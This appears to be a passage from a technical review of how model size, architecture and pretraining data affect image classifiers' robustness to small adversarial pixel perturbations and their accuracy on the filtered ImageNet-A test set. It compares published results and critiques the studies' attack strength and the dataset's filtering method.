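The curves differed between families, and some of the more accurate models lost accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grew. Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24 are transformers with 82% to 84% ordinary accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone. Their curves fell more steeply than that of ViT-L, which starts at only 75.2% but held up best against larger perturbations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steeply falling models have decision boundaries close to the photographs, and that ViT's loss changes more smoothly as the pixels change.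 Both explanations are interpretations of the curves that the benchmark didn't test separately.

ImageNet-21K pretraining made ConvNeXt and ViT models more robust but not Swin models, although it raised the ordinary accuracy of all three families. The most robust standard-trained model in the benchmark was a ViT-L pretrained this way. Liu and colleagues suspect that ViT benefits because it has few built-in assumptions about images, so extra data keeps it from learning misleading features. This would explain the difference between ViT and Swin, but ConvNeXt also became more robust despite being a convolutional network with strong built-in assumptions.

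Their results for self-supervised pretraining are also mixed. A ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v3, which learns to match differently altered copies of the same image, was more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50. The paper is inconsistent about MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The main text reports that MAE made ViT less robust, especially at large perturbation budgets, while the appendix reports an improvement.

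The largest standard-trained classifiers in these studies were tested at budgets well above 4/255. Orhan's Instagram-trained network, with 829 million parameters, had 0.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at up to about 15 gray levels. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, tested EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network with 480 million parameters, at a budget of 16 gray levels.

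Noisy Student training starts with a smaller EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, the teacher, which labels 300 million unlabelled photographs. A larger network, the student, then trains on ImageNet and the photographs that the teacher labelled confidently. The training adds noise by distorting the images and switching off parts of the network at random. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and the published model took three rounds. All the noise is random, so this still counts as standard training.

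Under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 16 gray levels, EfficientNet-L2 had 1.1% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone and 4.4% when trained with the Noisy Student method. Noisy Student also raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7%. Both versions have the same architecture, so the gains come from the extra images and the training method, and the comparison does not show the effect of model size.

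The 4.4% is hard to compare with other results because the network takes images 800 pixels on a side. These have 1.92 million values, about 13 times as many as a 224-pixel image, and Xie and colleagues warn that vulnerability can grow with the number of input values. Ten attack steps may also be too few, as they were for Orhan's models at a similar budget. Under FGSM, the Noisy Student model's advantage was 11 percentage points at two gray levels and grew with the budget.

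### One gray level

At a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy is far enough from zero to compare models. The most detailed study is *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021). It uses existing ResNets and Vision Transformers, each in three versions: trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images), pretrained on ImageNet-21K (about 12.8 million by the paper's count), or pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. The pretrained models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Every architecture appears with every training set, so the effects of model size and training data can be separated.

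ResNet-101x3 has 101 layers, each three times the standard width, and ViT-B/16 is the base-size transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Most of the models take images of 384 × 384 pixels.

The attack was PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with eight steps of one eighth of a gray level each, run on 1,000 validation images. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, under this attack and on ImageNet-A.

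| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet only: PGD | ImageNet only: ImageNet-A | ImageNet-21K: PGD | ImageNet-21K: ImageNet-A | JFT-300M: PGD | JFT-300M: ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 40.2 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 51.2 |
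| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 17.2 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 12.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 24.7 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 22.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 16.2 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 44.0 |

ViT-L/32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K has the highest accuracy under attack, at 24.7%. It classified 81.9% of the unaltered images correctly, so changes of at most one gray level made it fail on about 70% of the images it had classified correctly.

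For ResNets trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, accuracy under attack rises steadily with size, from 2.0% at 45 million parameters to 10.5% at 965 million. ImageNet-A accuracy rises less, from 6.3% to 11.6%. Both gains are small for a 21-fold increase in parameters.

With 300 million pretraining images, the same growth in ResNet size raises ImageNet-A accuracy from 18.8% to 51.2%, but accuracy under attack only from 8.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy under attack also stops rising before the largest model. ResNet-152x4 has more than twice the parameters of ResNet-101x3 but scores 1.6 points lower with JFT-300M and 0.5 points lower with ImageNet-21K. These differences are too small to show a real decline on 1,000 images, but there is no sign of a gain either. Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns beyond about 300 million parameters. Only two of the attacked architectures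 are much larger than that, and both are ResNets, because the study did not attack its largest transformer, ViT-H/14, whose input size differs.

The trend with model size is less consistent for the transformers. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L does slightly worse under attack than ViT-B at both patch sizes. After pretraining on either larger set, ViT-L does better in all four comparisons. The largest gain is with JFT-300M pretraining, from 5.4% for ViT-B/16 to 19.7% for ViT-L/16.

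Much of that jump comes from ViT-B/16's low accuracy under attack after pretraining on JFT-300M. Its accuracy under attack falls from 14.3% to 10.3% to 5.4% as the pretraining set grows, while its accuracy on unaltered images rises from 77.8% to 83.4% to 85.6%. ViT-B/32's accuracy under attack also falls as the pretraining set grows. Between ImageNet alone and JFT-300M, robustness improves for all four ResNets and both large transformers but worsens for both base-size transformers. The summary by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, that larger pretraining sets improve robustness to these perturbations, therefore doesn't hold for the base-size transformers.

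Accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. ViT-B/32 trained only on ImageNet and ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M have almost the same accuracy under PGD (17.2% and 17.9%), but their ImageNet-A accuracies are 3.8% and 51.2%.

### Why these figures are generous

Eight steps of an eighth of a gray level add up to exactly one gray level. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, a pixel value that moves up $n_+$ times and down $n_-$ times ends at a distance of

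$$|\delta| = \alpha\,|n_+ - n_-| \le T\alpha = 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 1$$

A value reaches the edge of the budget only if all eight steps go in the same direction. If the gradient changes sign after six steps, the value ends half a gray level from where it started, even if the worst perturbation would put it at the edge. By contrast, the steps of the typical configuration in Durgule's study add up to five times the budget.

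The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attack starts from the original image and takes four steps of one gray level each, with a budget of four. The gradient first pushes both pixels up, then reverses direction on the second pixel.

| Step | Change (u, v) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | +1, +1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | +2, +2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | +3, +1 | 2.7 |
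| 4 | +4, 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | +4, −1 | −0.1 |

The classifier is still correct after four attack steps, so a researcher who stopped there would count the image as robust. A fifth step makes the classifier fail. The four-step attack was too short, and neither the classifier nor its gradient was misleading.

The attack by Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used only the cross-entropy loss, so some of the accuracies in their table may be well above the true values.

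Comparing their PGD and FGSM results suggests that the size effect is partly due to weak attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent at the same one-level budget for the ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M.

| Model | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 8 steps | Lost between FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 82.2 | 30.6 | 8.1 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 83.9 | 40.0 | 13.4 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 86.1 | 48.8 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
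| ResNet-152x4 | 86.1 | 52.7 | 17.9 | 34.8 |

The largest ResNet is 22 points more accurate than the smallest under a single-step attack, but less than 10 points more accurate under an eight-step attack. Larger models lose more accuracy when the attack improves. The effect of size might shrink further under AutoAttack at 1/255, but these results aren't enough to tell.

The number of attack steps also changes how the architectures compare. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, ResNets do better than their paired transformers under one-step FGSM, but the transformers do better in three of the four pairs under eight-step PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues think one step works unusually well against Vision Transformers because their first layer applies one large linear operation to each patch, so a single gradient gives a pattern that is coordinated across a wide area. They conclude that the two families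 are about equally vulnerable to PGD.

### Other tests on the same models

Perturbations of one gray level computed against a ResNet had little effect on a vision transformer, and vice versa. After pretraining on JFT-300M, ResNet-101x1 classified 82.2% of unaltered images correctly and 79.7% of images with perturbations computed against ViT-B/16. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell from 85.6% to 85.2% with perturbations computed against ResNet-101x1. Perturbations computed against each model itself reduced accuracy to 8.1% for ResNet-101x1 and 5.4% for ViT-B/16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations for transformers line up with the edges of the patches, while those for ResNets are more irregular.

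Another attack in the study shifts and rotates the photograph instead of changing its pixel values by a few levels. It tries every combination of nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels and 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees, for a total of 2,511 versions of each photograph, and counts a failure if any version fools the model. Because the search covers the whole grid without using gradients, a poor choice of step size can't make a model look more robust than it is. Both ResNets and transformers were vulnerable. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32-pixel patches did clearly worse, despite their relatively good results under PGD.

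A preference for shape over texture didn't predict robustness. On images with mixed shape and texture, like those in Orhan's study, ViT-B/16 pretrained on JFT-300M classified by shape 50.3% of the time and ResNet-101x3 48.1%, but their accuracies under PGD were 5.4% and 19.5%. On this test, the transformers with larger patches usually scored higher than those with smaller ones.

Accuracy on corrupted photographs and on paintings, embroidery and other renditions rose more, in percentage points, than accuracy under attack. Between ResNet-101x1 trained on ImageNet alone and ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 73.4% on corrupted images, from 23.0% to 68.5% on renditions, and from 2.0% to 17.9% under PGD.

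### How far the nearest harmful perturbation is

A study can also avoid choosing a perturbation budget by measuring the minimum perturbation for each image. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* for 18 ImageNet classifiers that appeared between 2012 and 2017. The models range from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19 with 144 million, and none had extra training data or adversarial training. For each model, they took up to 1,000 validation images that it classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a randomly chosen wrong label.

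They found that more accurate models tend to need smaller changes. On the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the L-infinity distance $d$ follows

$$d = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\mathrm{acc}) + 6.2\,\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

where acc is ordinary accuracy as a fraction and the pixel range is 1. Cutting the error rate in half changes the first term by 2.9 × ln 2 ≈ 2.0, so the distance shrinks by about 0.02, or five gray levels. Multiplying by 255 gives the distances that the formula assigns to the six models used to fit it.

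| Model | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | Fitted distance (gray levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 71.1% | 6.6 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 61 | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56 | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 89 | 82.7% | 2.8 |

AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 have nearly the same number of parameters, but AlexNet's fitted distance is twice that of ResNet-v2-152. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size, and that models from the same family have similar robustness whatever their depth. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper models were slightly more robust in the L-infinity norm, which agrees with the small gains for ResNets at one gray level.

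These distances are large compared with 1/255, a change of one gray level, which was enough to make models misclassify most photographs. The main reason is that this attack had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any error. The distances are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how much change an attacker needs. Su and colleagues also set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, the same choice that limits the attack by Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

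The formula is weaker evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness than it may appear, because Su and colleagues fitted it only to models on the Pareto frontier, those that no other model beats on both measures. Higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness along such a frontier, because the frontier excludes any model that is both less accurate and less robust than another. Models off the frontier don't follow this pattern. A MobileNet with about 1.4 million parameters and 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable models, while AlexNet, with similar accuracy, was the most robust.

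Two checks do support the general direction. Su and colleagues repeated the test on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and the trend remained. They did this because more accurate models also classify harder photographs correctly, and those photographs may lie closer to a decision boundary, which alone could explain the smaller distances. They also computed CLEVER scores, which estimate a lower bound on the minimum perturbation without running an attack, for 100 images per model. These scores also fell as accuracy rose.

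The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the formula gives a distance of zero at an ordinary accuracy of about 88%, and a model with a distance of zero would misclassify unmodified images. EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training reached 88.4%, and ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M reached 88.3%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that ResNets with higher ordinary accuracy generally kept more accuracy under attack. The decline that Su and colleagues measured is therefore better read as a difference between the architectures of 2012 to 2017 than as a general rule about accuracy or size.

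### Transformer size under several attacks

Even within one model family and at one perturbation budget, the ranking by size can depend on the attack. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) compared three Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K: ViT-S with 49 million parameters, ViT-B with 87 million and ViT-L with 304 million. It also tested ResNet-50, the related ResNeXt-50, VGG-16, and several transformers with added components for local detail. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models classified correctly, which excluded harder photographs.

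Under PGD at 1/255, ViT-S was the most robust. ViT-L was about as robust as ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, which have only 23 and 25 million parameters, and ViT-B was less robust than either. VGG-16 was the least robust, although it has 138 million parameters, more than any other model in the comparison except ViT-L. ViT-S was also the most robust under AutoAttack, averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4/255, and against universal perturbations, which use a single pattern of changes to attack many images.

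The models ranked differently under other attacks. Under FGSM, ViT-L was more robust than ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, which were more robust than ViT-S and ViT-B. Under the L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack at 8/255, ViT-B and ViT-L were the most robust. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that a larger architecture such as ViT-L doesn't necessarily improve robustness.

They also conclude that transformers in general are more robust than convolutional networks. Their L-infinity results support this only in part, since a ResNet-50 matched a transformer 13 times its size. Their PGD attack took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so here too it could only just reach the edge of the allowed region. The AutoAttack result is therefore better evidence, but it is averaged over three budgets and doesn't show whether the ranking was the same at each.

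Across the studies, ViT-L is more robust than ViT-B at one gray level after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. In the ViT-S comparison, the smaller model is more robust. That ViT-S has an unusual design, with only eight layers, each as wide as those of ViT-B, and more than twice as many parameters as the ViT-S in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

### What the evidence covers

Under attacks limited to one gray level per pixel, larger standard-trained models often keep somewhat more accuracy than smaller ones. The gain between neighbouring sizes is up to about 14 points and usually much less. It depends on the architecture and the training data, and seems to level off around 300 to 400 million parameters. Stronger attacks could lower the accuracies behind these comparisons. At the usual perturbation budgets, accuracy is close to zero, and no study covered here found a model size at which that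 changes.

These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest network tested has 965 million parameters. The experiments don't include white-box attacks on the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.14 billion. Liu and colleagues used CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, only as a starting point for adversarial training. The results therefore don't directly show how robust standard-trained models are above a billion parameters.

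### "Larger is more robust" and adversarial training

The claim that larger models are more robust mostly concerns adversarially trained models. Liu and colleagues make it explicitly for those models, but find little connection between size and robustness for standard-trained models in the same benchmark. In their tests, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models under AutoAttack at 4/255 rises with size in every family.

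| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S, -B, -L | 54.3 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S, -B, -L | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| XCiT-S, -M, -L | 43.1 | 47.0 | 49.6 |
| ViT-S, -B | 43.7 | 49.7 | not tested |

Robust accuracy rises by 12.6 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, as the parameter count grows from 24 to 57 million. By comparison, standard-trained ResNets gained 8.5 points from a 21-fold increase in parameters, at a perturbation budget one quarter as large.

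The CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison because it includes three networks of different sizes from one paper, all trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. At 8/255, RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 58.5% for a ResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Here too, the gains shrink as the networks grow. They are smaller still for three XCiT transformers trained with another adversarial recipe, whose robust accuracies rise from 56.1% to 57.3% to 57.6%.

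Size is only one of several ways to improve an adversarially trained model. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-S with different combinations of ordinary training techniques. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 48.7% with none of them and 55.6% with stronger random distortions, image blending, label smoothing and averaging of the parameters over the course of training. That gain of 6.9 points is about the same as the gain from Swin-S to Swin-L, which has four times as many parameters.

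## ImageNet-A: how it was built and how scores rose with scale

Standard-trained classifiers of every size fail almost completely against worst-case perturbations of four gray levels, but the best accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen from roughly zero to more than 80%. Much of this rise comes from better recognition of hard photographs. Some of it comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs, because their procedure guaranteed that one particular network would score near zero.

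### The filtering procedure

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be an obvious mistake. We learn more about a classifier when it mistakes a Persian cat for a candle than when it mixes up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They dropped classes that are rare, such as snow leopard, that have changed a lot since 2012, such as iPod, or that often serve as backdrops, such as valley. They also dropped overlapping classes, such as bee and honeycomb. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on regular ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes.

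They then built the test set in five steps:

1. Download images for each class from iNaturalist (where users post and label pictures of wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on the users' own labels and tags.
2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each image, and delete the image if any crop gets the right answer. The ten crops are five patches of the photograph and their mirror images.
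3. Delete the image if either classifier gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 images for each kind of confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx, so that no single mistake dominates.
5. Go through what is left by hand and select clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

Both classifiers were trained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned one on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. They needed outside photographs because ImageNet's test set is so small that the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

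For dragonflies, the numbers fell as follows.

| Stage | Images left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on each confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Selected by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand made it into the set. The final selection was small more because of limited time than a shortage of good images, since the researchers say they could have selected hundreds more. The two ResNet-50s recognised the dragonfly, or came fairly close, in 89% of the downloaded photographs. ImageNet-A is therefore a collection of rare failures, so accuracy on it doesn't estimate how often a classifier goes wrong on photographs from these websites.

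Graduate students selected the images by hand over several months, after memorising the list of classes. Basart, one of the dataset's creators, explains in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that a "high-quality" image had to show a single, recognisable instance of the target class. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much the sets of images differ using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A.

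### Why ResNet-50 scores zero

ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A is not a useful measure of the network, because the filter removed the photographs that it classified correctly. Published accuracies for the standard version range from 0.0% to 0.2%, below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes.

For any other model, the score depends on how many of ResNet-50's mistakes it shares. Leaving aside the confidence rule and the manual selection, if $E_R$ is the set of downloaded images that ResNet-50 gets wrong and $E_M$ the set that model $M$ gets wrong, then

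$$\mathrm{score}(M) = 1 - \frac{|E_R \cap E_M|}{|E_R|}$$

A model can raise its ImageNet-A score by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones from the filter network. Suppose the researchers start with 10,000 photographs and the filter network gets 1,000 wrong.

| Model | Mistakes on all 10,000 | Mistakes shared with the filter | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Score on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
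| Filter network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0% |
| Model A | 1,000 | 980 | 90% | 2% |
| Model B | 1,000 | 500 | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | 500 | 500 | 95% | 50% |

Models B and C tie on the filtered set, although B makes twice as many mistakes overall. The difference doesn't show up because the set contains none of the photographs that B gets wrong and the filter network gets right.

Real networks show both effects. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, so two copies of the same design share nearly all of these mistakes, like Model A in the table. VGG-16, an older and less accurate network, scored 2.63%. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 has higher ordinary accuracy than VGG-16 (75.9% against 71.4%) but a lower ImageNet-A score (0.1% against 2.8%).

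The artefact can reverse the apparent effect of a training method. In the same benchmark, adversarial training lowers the ImageNet-A score of every design with both figures except ResNet-50, for example from 41.3% to 14.1% for the largest ConvNeXt. ResNet-50's score rises from 0.1% to 2.6%, probably only because the adversarially trained network has different parameters from the one used for filtering. When Hendrycks and colleagues used their newly trained ResNet-50 as the baseline, adversarial training lowered the score from 2.17% to 1.68%.

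### The knee in the curve

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The curve bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on the ordinary photographs comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

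The test's design makes scores rise faster on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet as models approach perfect accuracy on both. ResNet-50 scores about 90% on ordinary ImageNet images from these classes but near zero on ImageNet-A. A model that improved from there to perfect accuracy on both sets would therefore gain an average of about ten points on ImageNet-A for every point on ImageNet, whatever it had learned.

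On test sets that researchers collected without filtering against a model, accuracy drops less at first than on filtered sets, but later models close the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test, and they point to a similar case in language research. When Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later the language model BERT reached 86%. They suggest that filtering can create tests that are hard only for the kind of model that existed at the time.

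"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, reports that the photographs also fool networks that played no part in the filtering, and presents this as evidence of shared weaknesses. Basart defines this "transfer" as unseen models doing about as badly, on average, as the network used for filtering. This was true of the convolutional networks of the time, such as DenseNet-121, which scored about 2%, but it is no longer true of models that score 50% or more. Both findings can be right, because a weakness can be common to one generation of networks and largely absent from the next.

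Models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can also have very different ImageNet-A accuracy, so the knee isn't a fixed relationship between the two. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the caption-trained model CLIP ViT-L/14 zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP picks the class whose written name best matches the image. It had 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.3% on ImageNet-A, while the paper's ResNet-50 had 75.8% and 0.2%.

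### Model size and pretraining data

Liu and colleagues give ImageNet-A scores for models of several sizes, with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, so readers can separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining data. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet alone | With ImageNet-21K pretraining | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 31.3 | 44.8 | 13.5 |
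| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 36.6 | 54.6 | 18.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 18.5 |
| Swin-S | 47 | 33.0 | 43.9 | 10.9 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 35.8 | 51.8 | 16.0 |
| Swin-L | 187 | not tested | 61.0 | |
| ViT-S | 21 | 8.8 | 27.3 | 18.5 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 11.4 | 44.5 | 33.1 |
| ViT-L | 290 | 11.3 | 56.1 | 44.8 |

Quadrupling ConvNeXt's parameters adds 10.0 points to its ImageNet-A score when the models are trained only on ImageNet, and 15.0 points when they are pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining itself adds more than that at two of the three sizes, and its effect grows with model size. The two Swin models that have scores both with and without pretraining follow the same pattern.

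The Vision Transformer is the extreme case. With training on ImageNet alone, growing the model from 21 to 290 million parameters adds 2.5 points, and the large model does no better than the base one. With pretraining on extra data, the same growth adds 28.8 points. ViT-L scores 11.3% without the extra data and 56.1% with it. Larger ViTs thus get most of their advantage from making better use of more data, as did the ResNets tested by Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

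However, ViT's poor result on ImageNet alone depends on how it was trained. DeiT is a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet but with much heavier distortion and blending of the images. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, its three sizes scored 7.3%, 19.1% and 28.2%, with larger versions doing better. The self-supervised method MAE also helps, using only ImageNet's own training photographs. Liu and colleagues found that it raised ViT-B from 11.4% to 37.7% and ViT-L from 11.3% to 50.6%. Most of the gain that ImageNet-21K brings to ViT-L is therefore available without more photographs.

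Architecture also affects the score. ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same number of parameters and were all trained only on ImageNet, but ViT-B scores 11.4% and the other two about 36%. Among older networks, parameter count does not predict the score. VGG-19 has 137 million parameters and scores 2.4%, while DenseNet-121 has 8 million and scores 2.6%.

For ResNets, the measured gain from size depends on which ResNet-50 is the baseline. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 scores 0.1%, ResNet-101 5.1% and ResNet-152 6.4%, an apparent gain of 6.3 points. With the newly trained ResNet-50 from Hendrycks and colleagues, the scores are 2.2%, 4.7% and 6.1%, a gain of 3.9 points. More than a third of the apparent gain came from using the filter network as the baseline.

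The early tests led Hendrycks and colleagues to expect more from new architectures than from more data. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its score by 9.2 points, to 11.4%, while replacing its building blocks with a newer design called Res2Net raised it to 14.6% without extra data. Changing how training images are distorted or combined helped less, and the best such method, CutMix, reached 7.3%. However, their data experiment used a small model, and later results show that small models benefit least from pretraining. They were right that architecture matters, since Swin and ConvNeXt gain far more from design than any ResNet gained from size.

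*Natural Adversarial Examples* also reports that ResNet-50, after fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A, still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. Those 6,000 training photographs were not enough for a network of this size to learn to classify the others.

Very large training sets also call for caution because they may include some of the test photographs or closely related ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that images collected from the internet may have the same origin as those in ImageNet-A. They didn't measure how often this overlap occurs.

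### Scores near human accuracy

In 2019, EfficientNet-L2 reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A with Noisy Student training. That is 12 points above CLIP ViT-L/14, 23 points above the best model in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, and close to the estimated 90% for people. The network was scaled up in every way, with many parameters, many extra training images and a high input resolution.

*Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, introduces a family of image and video models that learn from captions, and reports 86.6% for "average zero-shot ImageNet robustness". This is an average over several test sets, so it can't be compared directly with the 83.7% on ImageNet-A. It does show that a model not trained on ImageNet's labels now scores far higher on hard variants of ImageNet than ImageNet-trained classifiers did in 2020.

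### Backgrounds and small objects

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described how classifiers go wrong. Many mistakes come from the surroundings, because networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Others come from overgeneralizing a visual pattern, such as labeling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders).

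Li and colleagues tested how much of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the background. They compared photographs of stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet and ImageNet-A and noticed that the ImageNet-A ones had more clutter, smaller animals and stranger settings, such as a stingray lying on a shore. They then took 100 random ImageNet-A images and highlighted the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50's answers. The network got 6% of the images right. In about 70% of its mistakes, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object.

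To help the networks find the object, the team then trained object detectors with ordinary classifiers as their core. A detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence. ImageNet includes boxes for some of its training images, 110,664 of them in the 200 classes, and the team trained on about four fifths of these. To turn a detector back into a classifier, they took the label of its most confident box.

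Training EfficientNet-B7 in this way would have taken too much compute, so a different network proposed 20 regions per photograph, EfficientNet-B7 classified each one, and the researchers kept its most confident prediction. In a separate experiment, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects, and the researchers ran the original classifiers on the cropped images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

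| Network | Whole photograph | Whole photograph, 800 × 600 input | With a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 38.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | not tested | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | not tested | 54.0 | 59.6 |

SE-ResNeXt adds a form of attention to ResNeXt. AdvProp uses adversarially perturbed images as additional training data, so the model in the last row isn't standard-trained. The first three networks normally take 224 × 224 images, and EfficientNet-B7 takes 600 × 600.

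Every network does better when something else locates the object. The detectors received extra supervision from bounding boxes, so they aren't a pure test of localisation. The hand-cropped images avoid this problem because the classifiers themselves didn't change. EfficientNet-B7 leads ResNet-50 by 38 points on whole photographs and by 24 points on cropped ones. By this measure, over a third of its advantage comes from coping with the background and the size of the object, and the rest comes from recognising the object once it fills the frame. The split is approximate, partly because ResNet-50's score of zero results from the filter and partly because the two networks take inputs of different sizes.

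Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object when the network resizes the crop to its usual input size. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by the object's size in the original frame and gave ResNet-50 each crop at roughly that size. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% at the standard input size. They attribute the first 16.9 points to removing the background and the other 8.2 to enlargement.

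| Longer side of the object, as a share of the frame | Photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy, original size | Accuracy at double that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7 | 37.6 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6 | 27.5 |
| Under 1/16 | 118 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| All | 7,373 | 16.9 | 27.0 |

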